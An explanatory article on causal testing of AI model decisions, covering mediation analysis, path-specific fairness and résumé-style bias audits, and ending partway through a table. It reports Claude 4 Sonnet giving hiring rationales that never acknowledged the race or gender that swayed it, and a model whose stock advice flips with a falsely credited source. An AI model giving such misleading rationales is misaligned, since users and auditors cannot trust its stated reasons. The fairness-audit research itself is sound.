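# Causal testing of decision pathways in AI models for bias, inconsistency and vulnerability

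## What causal testing of a model's decisions is

Causal testing uses experiments to find out why an AI model makes the decisions it does. A tester changes one thing (a word in the input, a signal inside the model, a line of its written reasoning), keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the decision changes. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are increasingly used in hiring, lending and medical triage.

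In a hiring example from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé twice, once under the name Tamika Williams (she/her) and once under Todd Baker (he/him). The prompt described an IT opening at Meta with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview slots. The model accepted Williams and rejected Baker, giving plausible reasons for each decision that didn't mention race or gender. It treated a career in government and military IT as transferable for Williams but as a drawback for Baker. It criticized the résumé's format both times but counted this only against Baker.

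A single pair of answers doesn't show which difference between the two copies, if any, affected the model's decision. The names suggest different races and genders, and the pronouns and email addresses differ too. Language models also usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same résumé under the same name might get a yes one time and a no the next. A careful tester would therefore resubmit each copy unchanged a few times, then change only the pronoun, then only the name, and repeat all of this on many résumés. Karvonen and Marks tested many résumés, and in this scenario the model's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and for female candidates, so the name and pronoun do affect its decisions. Explaining how they do so is harder, and requires some idea of what happens between the résumé and the "yes".

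### How a language model arrives at yes or no

A language model predicts the next piece of text. Software first splits the prompt into a sequence of words and fragments of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each piece, often thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head might carry something about "Tamika" from the top of the résumé to the last word of the prompt, where the answer will appear. MLPs transform the information at one position at a time, and much of the model's recall of facts also seems to happen in them. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer and position. A component is any part that a tester can change separately, such as a whole layer, an attention head or a single unit (neuron)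 inside an MLP.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write the work of layer n roughly like this:

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁) + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

Here h is the running list of numbers, and h′ₙ is that list after the attention heads have added their output. The experiments are practical because every component adds its output to this running total, so a tester can remove or replace one component's contribution and let the later layers continue from there.

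After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every piece of text it could write next. The simplest prompt that Karvonen and Marks used ends with "Answer:" and allows only "Yes" or "No", so the decision depends on two of those probabilities. Testers usually track the decision score, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Some made-up numbers show why they use logarithms. Suppose changing the name of an applicant for an interview takes "yes" from 55% to 48% and "no" from 45% to 52%. The score drops by 0.28, from 0.20 to −0.08, and the answer flips. For a stronger applicant, suppose the same change takes "yes" from 90% to 85% and "no" from 10% to 15%. The answer is still yes, but the score drops by 0.46, more than it did for the first applicant. A tester who only counted flipped answers would miss this larger effect.

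When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as Claude did with Williams and Baker, that reasoning becomes part of the input for its "yes" or "no". This is because the model predicts each word from all the text so far, including what it has already written.

### Watching a signal versus changing it

A decision pathway is the chain of components through which a feature of the input affects the decision. For the two résumés, early layers might associate the name with a race and a gender, some attention heads might carry that association to the final position, and late layers might adjust the score based on it. To check this guess, a tester needs interventions, which set part of the system to a chosen value and let everything after it run as usual.

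*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) puts this in the language of causal models. The network is a series of equations, each feeding the next, and an intervention rewrites one or more of them: it fixes a neuron at zero, say, or replaces an activation with the value it had on some other input. For a given input and a given intervention, the resulting activations and output probabilities are fully determined. (The randomness comes in afterwards, if the model draws its words by chance.)

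*Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) informally defines X as a cause of Y if a different value of X would have changed Y. Most causal research can't check this directly. A person with a headache either takes the aspirin or doesn't, and the other outcome is never observed, so medicine has to compare groups of patients. Someone testing a language model can run the same résumé twice, changing only the detail being tested, and compare the results.

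A signal inside a model can correlate with the model's decisions without causing them. Suppose a tester records the activations for a thousand real résumés and trains a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict each applicant's gender from them. The probe is accurate, and the signal it detects is stronger in the résumés that the model rejects. But if the women and men in the pool held different jobs, the model may be responding to the jobs. The signal may also be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem. An accurate probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even be detecting a different property that correlates with the intended one, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

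An intervention can distinguish between these explanations. The tester takes one résumé, resets only the model's gender signal to a neutral value, and lets the later layers run. If the decision score changes, and the reset affected nothing else, those layers were using the signal. Karvonen and Marks did something close to this in four models whose weights anyone can download. They found directions for race and gender (a direction is a line in the space of activations along which a concept varies) and moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along these directions. Hiring gaps that had reached 11 points shrank to less than 2.5. This is much better evidence than a probe could give that the bias depended on those directions.

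If the score doesn't change, the evidence is weaker, because the model may still be using a second copy of the gender information stored elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also raise this possibility.

### Bias, inconsistency and vulnerability

Testers mostly look for three kinds of fault. They overlap, but each needs a slightly different experiment.

A model is biased when an attribute that should not matter affects its decision. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests for this by changing only the irrelevant features of a case, such as the applicant's name, keeping relevant ones, such as qualifications, fixed, and counting how often the decision flips. Changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, which gives a baseline for noise. Across 11 recent models, swapping names and other demographic markers flipped 2.2% on average, which is within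 that noise. The models may still be biased, because a flip count misses changes in score that don't cross the decision threshold, and Karvonen and Marks found large demographic gaps when they added realistic detail about the employer.

The word "should" in that definition requires a judgement that experiments can't provide. That judgement is easy for names but harder for colleges. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who listed an affiliation with a historically Black college, but an employer might reasonably want to know where someone studied. The tester or the law has to define which effects count as bias before anyone can interpret the results.

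Testers can also easily change more than the one attribute they mean to test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories and asked five models for salary estimates. The male versions received higher estimates every time, by roughly 1% to 3%. But they also contained adjectives such as "decisive" where the female versions had words like "empathetic". A follow-up on 300 résumés varied the descriptive wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording explained the rest.

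A model can be inconsistent in two ways. The first is to decide differently on inputs that mean the same thing. "95% of patients survived the procedure" and "5% of patients died" state the same fact, so a model that changes its treatment recommendation between them is inconsistent, whichever recommendation is right. The second is to make a decision that does not follow from the reasons it gives. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for such unmentioned influences. On a loan-approval task with Google's Gemma-3-12b model, its method detected the influence of gender in all five runs and of the applicant's English proficiency in four. Keita and colleagues describe a model's rationale as an output it was asked to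 write, which need not record how it reached its answer.

A vulnerability here means a component through which a small or hostile change to the input produces a wrong decision. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model reads about a company with $285 million in revenue and 28% growth. It recommends buying the stock when the analysis is credited to "JP Morgan's top analyst", but changes its recommendation to "hold" when the same figures are credited to a retail investor's blog. Anyone promoting a stock could exploit this by falsely crediting their analysis to a more prestigious source. Changing the source reveals the weakness, but to find the component responsible, the tester has to examine the model's internals and identify which heads or neurons carry information about the analyst's credentials to the decision.

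### Two uses of the term

"Causal testing" has two relevant meanings. In software engineering it refers mainly to experiments on inputs. Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2018), in *Causal Testing*, start from a test that a program fails and look for the smallest change of input that makes it pass. In their rental example, which is close to the résumé case, two applications differ in one entry and the software crashes on only one of them, so that entry is the likely cause. They also compare the steps the program executes in the two runs, so their method examines the program's internal workings as well as its inputs. Clark and colleagues treat the software strictly as a black box. Because their simulators can take hours to run, they estimate causal effects statistically from existing runs. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) applies the engineering approach to AI systems that read tables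 of data, using the causal links between sensitive attributes and the other columns to generate better test cases. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, causal tests are interventions on the internals. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) groups several such methods because they all replace or disturb internal states and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

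### Where a tester can intervene

The input is the easiest place to intervene. Anyone who can send a model two prompts can run the experiment, and the result includes every effect the change has on the output, but it doesn't show how the model produced them. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answers on every test case, compute them quite differently, and then disagree on the first unfamiliar case.

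Interventions on a model's internals can separate the routes, but they require access to its activations. For Claude 4 Sonnet, only Anthropic and those it gives access can intervene this way. Karvonen and Marks tested that model only through its answers, and ran their internal experiments on downloadable models from Google and Mistral.

That leaves the written reasoning, which a tester can delete, reverse or replace before the model gives its answer. Suppose a tester takes the reasoning Claude wrote for Tamika Williams, changes the name and pronouns, places it under Todd Baker's résumé and asks only for the final yes or no. If the answer changes from no to yes, the name probably had most of its effect earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning. If the answer is still no, the name affects the decision by some route other than the written reasoning.

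## What the tests estimate: effects along pathways

Placing one applicant's reasoning under another's résumé, as in the last example, splits the effect of a name into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that does not. Pearl defined these two parts for causal systems in general in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). Testers now apply his definitions to the internals of language models.

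### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take one résumé and two names, coded n = 0 and n = 1. Pick an internal component, such as an attention head, as the mediator, which means an intermediate variable that carries some of the name's effect on the decision. Let M(0) and M(1) be the values the mediator takes by itself in the ordinary runs with each name, and let S(n, m) be the decision score when the name is n and the mediator has the value m. Then:

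Total effect = S(1, M(1)) − S(0, M(0))

Natural direct effect = S(1, M(0)) − S(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = S(0, M(1)) − S(0, M(0))

The total effect is the difference between the two ordinary runs. To get the direct effect, the tester changes the name but keeps the mediator at its value from the old run, so any remaining change must have bypassed the mediator. To get the indirect effect, the tester keeps the old name but gives the mediator its value from the new run, so any change must have passed through the mediator. Averaging each effect over many résumés gives its value for the whole set.

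The word "natural" refers to where the mediator's value comes from. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient's recovery, because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not the patient is treated, the drug does have an effect. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect, because someone has chosen the mediator's value. A tester who sets a component to zero similarly chooses its value, and may get a different result from one who uses the component's value on another résumé.

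### Two signals that interact

Suppose the name affects the score through two internal signals, u = n and v = 1 − 0.5n. For example, u could record the group the name suggests, and v could be the model's estimate of how well the applicant's experience fits the job. The score is 2v − u + uv, and the model accepts anyone who scores 1.5 or more. The first name (n = 0) gives u = 0 and v = 1, for a score of 2. The second (n = 1) gives u = 1 and v = 0.5, for a score of 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The total effect is −1.5, and the model rejects the second applicant.

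By intervening on the signals one at a time, a tester can also produce the two combinations that never occur in an ordinary run:

| | v = 1 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 2 (first name: accept) | 1 (reject) |
| u = 1 | 2 (accept) | 0.5 (second name: reject) |

Starting from the first name, moving v alone to 0.5 lowers the score to 1, an effect of −1, and the applicant loses the interview. Moving u alone to 1 leaves the score at 2, an effect of 0. With v as the mediator, the first is the natural indirect effect and the second is the natural direct effect. They add up to −1, but the total effect is −1.5, so a tester who stopped here would wrongly report that all of the bias runs through v and that u is irrelevant.

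The test can also start from the second name and restore the signals one at a time to their values under the first. Restoring v to 1 raises the score from 0.5 to 2, which closes the entire gap. The recovered share, the fraction of the difference between the two runs that the change restores, is 100%. Restoring u to 0 raises the score to 1, a recovered share of 33%. The shares add up to 133%, and u now has an effect, although it had none when the test started from the first name.

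The product uv causes both results. The terms containing u add up to u(v − 1), so u makes no difference while v is 1 but subtracts half a point once v has fallen to 0.5. That half point appears only when both signals have changed, so any rule for crediting it to one of them is a convention.

Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect of changing the first name to the second, minus the direct effect of changing it back, whether or not signals interact. Here that is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The more familiar formula, direct plus indirect, holds in linear models because reversing a change in them exactly reverses its effect. Language models are not linear, since attention, for example, multiplies signals together. So a claim that a component "carries 60% of the bias" means little unless the tester states which run was the starting point, and percentages for several components need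 not total 100.

### When pathways cancel

If the score is instead 2v + u, with the same two signals, the first name scores 2 + 0 = 2 and the second scores 1 + 1 = 2. A paired-input test, which compares the decisions on two inputs that differ in one attribute, finds no difference. But starting from the first name's run, switching only v to its value for the second name lowers the score to 1, and switching only u raises it to 3. The effects along the two pathways are therefore −1 and +1, which cancel when both signals change.

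Under the well-known standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. This model meets that standard if only the name changes.

US employment law gives some support to the opposite answer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black candidates challenged an employer's pass-fail exam as discriminatory. The employer argued that its final selections, the "bottom line", were not discriminatory, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a balanced bottom line was no defence. But before the ruling, most federal courts that had considered this defence had accepted it, as had federal guidelines of 1978, according to a critique of the ruling, *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990). The comparison with the model is also loose, because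 the candidates who failed the exam in *Teal* lost out while other members of their group gained. In the two-signal model, both effects fall on the same applicant, who ends up with the score that the other name would have received.

A stronger reason for concern is that the balance may not last. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis, so the two effects partly offset each other. The pill's direct effect is biologically stable, but its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant. Similarly, suppose a longer prompt or a different job halves the weight on u in the model. The second name now scores 1.5 against the first name's 2, a gap that no earlier paired-input test had found. Cancelling pathways could explain why Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they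 added realistic detail about the employer, but so could a bias that the detail itself triggers.

Cancelling pathways are therefore better described as a hidden weakness than as a harm. They harm nobody on the résumés tested, but an auditor who knows about them has reason to test many more résumés.

### Which pathways are legitimate

So far every pathway from the name has counted the same. In many decisions people think some routes are acceptable and others are not. The standard case is graduate admission to Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants. As Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, recount, the rates within each department were about the same. Women had applied more often to departments that admitted few people. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific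 Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect of gender through choice of department as fair, and a direct effect of gender on the committee's decision as unfair. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. For a chosen set of paths, the quantity to measure is:

Path-specific effect = average score with n = 1 along the chosen paths and n = 0 elsewhere − average score with n = 0 everywhere

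If the set contains every path, this is the total effect, and *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that path-specific fairness then becomes counterfactual fairness. The model with the score 2v + u satisfies counterfactual fairness. It fails path-specific fairness if only the path through u is judged unfair, because the effect along that path is +1.

Researchers disagree about how much causal definitions of fairness add to comparing groups' rates of favourable decisions. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also has equal rates across groups, and that any algorithm with equal rates can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), who helped propose counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic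 Parity, and Other Observations* that equal rates are a fact about groups, whereas his definition concerns what would have happened to an individual. For any predictor with equal rates, he argues, one can construct a world that fits all the same data but in which the predictor treats individuals unfairly. The distinction matters for testing because equal acceptance rates across a pool of applicants don't show what the model would have done with one of those résumés under another name.

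In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths, and call the choice of which paths to disallow "a domain specific issue". In their example, gender affects a hiring decision at a construction agency directly, and also through the number of children an applicant has and a test of physical strength. They would disallow the direct path and the path through children, but allow the path through the strength test because the work requires strength. For an accounting job, the same test could be discriminatory.

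Binkyte and colleagues divide mediators into explaining variables, which can justify a disparity, and proxies, which can't. In their hiring example, a record of community service is an explaining variable and a home address is a proxy. They would have experts in the field sort the mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, likewise have engineers detect bias and leave its interpretation to social scientists, policymakers and lawyers. They also match the pathways to two doctrines of US law. Disparate treatment concerns the direct path from the protected attribute to the decision. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that harm a group, with an exception for "business necessity", which lets an employer use a factor correlated with race or sex if the job requires it.

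*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. This is a weakness because an institution under audit has an interest in admitting as many paths as possible. The tests can only measure how large an effect is accepted under each classification.

The sorting is also harder to apply inside a network. People can argue about education and strength tests, but an activation has no label, and one component may carry information about both gender and experience. If two résumés differ only in the name, the qualifications are the same, so a gender effect can't be defended as acting through qualifications. A signal like v may seem acceptable because it tracks "fit with the job", but if it falls when only the name changes, the model is rating the same experience lower. In medicine,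 by contrast, a patient's sex can legitimately change the risk of a disease and therefore the right advice.

### Why networks are easier than people

Estimating a natural indirect effect requires an unusual combination, the score under the first name with the mediator as it would have been under the second. A tester can create this combination in a network by running the résumé with the second name and saving the mediator's activation, then running it with the first name, replacing the activation with the saved one and recording the score. In 2020, Vig and colleagues were the first to apply mediation analysis to a language model in this way.

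Nobody can do this with people. To find the indirect effect of Pearl's drug, a researcher would have to withhold the drug from patients while giving each of them the amount of aspirin they would have taken if treated. Even a randomized trial can't reveal that amount for each patient. With data on a society, researchers therefore have to identify the effect, which means showing that it can be calculated from observed frequencies if certain assumptions hold. In the simplest case, with no confounding, Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect of an attribute X on an outcome Y with mediator M is:

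Natural direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] · P(M = m | X = 0)

The estimate is the difference between the two groups at each level of the mediator, averaged according to how common each level is in the group X = 0. In hiring, this means comparing men and women with the same education, then weighting the differences by how education is distributed among the men, if men are the group X = 0.

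*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions behind the general version of this calculation. The first three are that the measured background variables account for every common cause of the attribute and the outcome, of the mediator and the outcome, and of the attribute and the mediator. The fourth is that, among people with the same background, the education someone would have had as a man is statistically independent of how an employer would treat that person as a woman with a given education. No experiment on people can check the fourth assumption directly, because it involves the same person as both a man and a woman.

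Nabi and Shpitser use invented numbers to show that observed frequencies can hide a large effect. In their example, men have far more criminal convictions than women, and employers prefer men. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of applicants with a conviction and 12.5% of those without one. The observed rates are 6% and 5%, because the preference for men offsets the penalty for a conviction. Researchers can correct the estimate by adjusting for gender, which affects both convictions and hiring. When nobody has recorded such a common cause, Nabi and Shpitser suggest finding a measurable stand-in, calculating bounds, or measuring a wider bundle of paths that includes the one of interest. The last option works only if all the paths push in the same direction, because opposing effects can cancel out.

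Their analysis of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows how much the estimate depends on such choices. They had no access to the tool, so they fitted a model to its published scores. They assumed that prior convictions are fair to consider, and their "best guess" was that a white defendant's odds of a high-risk prediction would be 2.1 times higher had he been black. Someone who thinks that policing makes convictions an unfair measure would choose different paths and get a different estimate.

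The network's advantage is greater for longer pathways. Pearl notes that an effect along one chain of several mediators may be impossible to identify from data, even when there is no hidden confounding. In a network, the tester can measure that effect by choosing, at each connection, whether to pass on the value from the first run or the second. The result is exact for that résumé and those two runs, though more than one account of the pathways may fit it.

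Network effects and social effects also differ in what counts as direct. When a tester changes only the name on a résumé, the result is the total effect of the name on the model. In a causal diagram of society, it is closer to a direct effect of race or gender, because the test holds fixed education and work history, which a person's race or gender may have influenced. Nabi and Shpitser interpret the classic name-swapping experiments on human employers this way. A model could show no effect in any name swap and still reproduce all the inequality already in the applicants' histories.

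### Separating the model's assumptions from the world's

A language model can also supply those histories. When asked for a profile of a 24-year-old white woman, it will invent her education, her income and whatever outcome the user cares about. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, May 2026) measures how the disparities among such invented people differ from those in the real population, and where the differences arise.

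The method makes two separations, the first by pathway. For each outcome, Plečko divides the gap between two groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators such as education and income, and a spurious effect from background differences that the attribute didn't cause. For instance, minority respondents in the surveys are younger on average, and younger people have less diabetes. The three parts add up exactly to the gap because Plečko measures the direct effect in one direction and the indirect effect in the other, as in Pearl's relation.

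The second separation is by mechanism, the process that generates each variable. Plečko starts with real survey records. He first has the model generate only the outcome, then the mediators (education and income) as well, and finally the whole record, and he recalculates all three effects each time. A change at the first step comes from the model's assumptions about the outcome, and a change at the second comes from its assumptions about education and income.

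Plečko tested 10 models with downloadable weights on 8,192 records from each of three US surveys from 2023. The study compared monthly marijuana use and diabetes between white and minority (black or Hispanic) adults, and salaries below $50,000 between men and women. The models wrote short stories about each person, and another language model extracted the facts from the stories. Its extractions matched a human reader's in 96.4% of the clear cases in a sample of 140.

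Two of the race results, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, show what the steps add:

| Effect of minority status | Real data | Model supplies outcome | Model also supplies mediators | Model supplies everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: marijuana use, direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | −1.8 ± 2.7 | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −1.0 ± 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B: diabetes, indirect | +2.7 ± 1.3 | +3.2 ± 1.3 | −0.1 ± 1.8 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

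In reality, minority adults use marijuana less than white adults of the same age, sex, education and income. In Gemma's stories they use it more, but only once Gemma also chooses the education and income. Plečko concludes that the model encodes a stereotype, but the evidence for this comes from the third column. When Gemma invents everything, the estimate is too uncertain to show a bias in either direction.

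The result for Qwen is firmer. In reality, minority adults have more diabetes, partly because of differences in education, income, weight and exercise. Among the people Qwen generates, this indirect effect is strongly reversed. The direct effect also changes sign, from +5.7 to −1.8, mostly at the first step. In medicine, underestimating illness in a group could do as much damage as overestimating it.

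In the real data, sex has a direct effect of 10.4 ± 1.9 points, meaning that women are more likely than men to earn under $50,000 even with the same age, education, hours and type of employer. The indirect and spurious effects are near zero. Plečko doesn't report the models' sex effects separately but pools them with the race results. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the 27 measured effects were larger than in reality, and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign. The second range probably overstates the reversals, because it counts any change of sign and three of the nine real-world effects are so close to zero that chance alone could flip them.

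The results also depend on the causal diagram. Plečko assumes that the surveys record every important common cause, so that nothing unmeasured affects both income and marijuana use, for example. Any effect that passes through a mediator missing from the survey, such as neighbourhood, counts as part of the "direct" effect. The size of each step may also depend on the order of replacement, for the same reason that the effects of u and v depended on the starting point. Plečko replaces the outcome first because the opposite order would require learning the real-world mechanisms from limited data.

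A follow-up paper, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), presents software that lets an analyst choose which effects to remove. The software draws each invented person's details from an adjusted version of the survey data and has the language model write the story around them. With every effect marked for removal, the gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When the analyst exempted education as a business necessity, part of the salary gap between men and women remained, as intended. The software overrides the language model's own assumptions without changing them.

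## Experiments on inputs: black-box bias audits and what they leave open

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, but can still run a causal experiment by choosing the inputs. Changing only the name on a résumé measures the name's total effect on the decision score. However, the auditor can't produce the mixed runs, such as S(0, M(1)), that would divide this effect between pathways.

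### From mailed résumés to language models

Economists developed the method to test employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or black-sounding name. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) points out that better résumés also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with black-sounding names.

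Résumé experiments compare averages over many employers, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. When a language model starts each request afresh, the first version can't affect its response to the second, so a tester can measure the difference for each résumé. In an early automated experiment of this kind, *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran 8,640 constructed sentences through 219 programs that rate the emotion in a text. Several gave consistently higher ratings for one race or gender.

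*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), is the closest adaptation of the résumé studies to current models. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically black or typically white. Fourteen models, told to act as an HR manager, answered "yes" or "no" to each candidate.

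Only the pairs with two different answers carry information about the gap. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, there were 543 pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes (call this b) and 792 in which only the black-named candidate did (c). The gap is (792 − 543) / 24,024, or 1.04 percentage points in favour of black names. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

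χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 248² / 1,335 ≈ 46

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very poor explanation.

About 5.6% of Qwen's pairs flipped. Basu and Chakraborty got flips in about 5% of cases just by changing punctuation or a synonym, so Qwen's rate alone wouldn't suggest bias. But meaningless flips should go in both directions about equally often, and Qwen's didn't. An audit that counts flips without recording their direction can therefore miss a gap that is present in the same answers.

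GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Among the later models, nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model they tested from the older generation.

### Comparing selection rates

Many audits compare how often a system selects members of different groups, without swapping anything in the inputs. They often use the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulators. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) explain in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's counts as initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then show that its criteria are relevant to the job.

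The rule uses a ratio, so it can treat equal percentage-point gaps differently. In the 2004 study, employers called back black-sounding names about two thirds as often as white-sounding ones, well below the threshold. The largest racial gap in the study by Gao and colleagues is almost the same in percentage points, but that model accepted 42% of candidates, so the less favoured group's rate was about 93% of the other's, well above the threshold.

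Comparing selection rates doesn't control for other differences between applicants. If a model selects 30% of men and 20% of women, it may be responding to gender or to differences in experience. A paired-input test separates these explanations by changing only the applicant's gender. But comparing rates can detect a problem that a paired-input test misses, such as a penalty for career breaks that gives a man and a woman with the same résumé the same result but excludes far more women overall.

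Equal hiring rates between groups can also hide a disparity. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, tested common methods that equalize these rates in the data used to train a hiring algorithm. Using data from a large résumé experiment on age discrimination, they found cases that looked fair by the usual measures but had a disparity of about 10%.

### Automated audits

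Themis, a testing tool that Galhotra, Brun and Meliou presented in 2017, computes two scores. The group discrimination score compares the rates at which groups receive an outcome, and the causal discrimination score is the fraction of inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes the output. Suppose a lender approves men with odd account numbers and women with even ones. The lender approves 50% of each group, so the group score is zero. But changing the applicant's gender reverses every decision, so the causal score is 100%.

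Themis generates test cases from the tester's description of the valid inputs. It doesn't need the right decision for any of them, because it only compares the program's outputs with each other. Running every possible input would take too long, so it samples until its estimate of discrimination is precise enough. Tests on 20 programs, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination, showed that some of those 12 still discriminated heavily.

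The causal score suits programs that take a short form as input and always give the same answer to the same input. A language model's answers can vary, so part of its score would be noise. The score also doesn't show which group benefits. Changing one field can also produce an impossible person, such as a man whose relationship to the head of household is "wife".

A newer approach turns several causal measures into ratings that buyers can compare. Lakkaraju, in *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens*, describes a tool called ARC, which alters a model's inputs, calculates scores for bias and instability, and groups the scores into levels. The formulas appear in Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues, in *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning*. Here T is something that should affect the output O, such as the emotion in a sentence, and Z is something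 that shouldn't, such as the gender of the person named:

- Average treatment effect: ATE = E[O | do(T = 1)] − E[O | do(T = 0)], where "do" means that the tester sets T and averages over the same mix of Z both times.
- Deconfounding impact: DIE = |ATE without adjusting for Z − ATE adjusted for Z|.
- Weighted rejection score: the sum of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for each of three confidence levels (95%, 70% and 60%) at which average outputs differ between groups.

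Suppose a program scores sad sentences 2 points below happy ones and subtracts another 0.2 if the name is a woman's. In the test data, women's names appear in 80% of the sad sentences and 20% of the happy ones. The unadjusted difference between sad and happy sentences is 2.12 points, because the names contribute 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. The difference adjusted for gender is 2, so the deconfounding impact is 0.12. If the tester spread the names evenly, the impact would be zero, although the program would still subtract 0.2 for women's names. The measure depends on both the program's bias and the imbalance in the data.

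The rejection score has a different weakness, which is that chance alone can raise it. A test at 60% confidence finds a difference 40% of the time when there is none. An unbiased program would therefore average 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.53 on a single comparison of two groups, out of a possible 2.4. A low rating doesn't establish bias, but it is a reason to run a proper paired test.

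### A large audit that found no bias

In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, plus Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

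Each domain had 12 applications, and each application appeared under 40 names, five for every combination of two genders and four groups (white, black, Hispanic and Asian). The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed.

Some sets were transparent and repeated the same application four times, under names associated with four different races. Others were disguised and contained four applications of different quality. Across these disguised sets, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single disguised prompt looks like a bias test, but the effect of race can be estimated across many of them. One control condition varied only a hobby or neighbourhood, and another used names from a single group.

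Three domains, four comparisons (black, Hispanic and Asian against white, and female against male) and three formats make 36 planned contrasts. At the usual 5% level, about two of these would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 was significant after the correction. In hiring, the yes rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for black names than for white names (95% interval for the difference −0.5 to +0.2). Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity benchmark. The interval for this estimate only just excludes zero, and the difference isn't significant after the correction.

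A null result is worth little unless the audit could have found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
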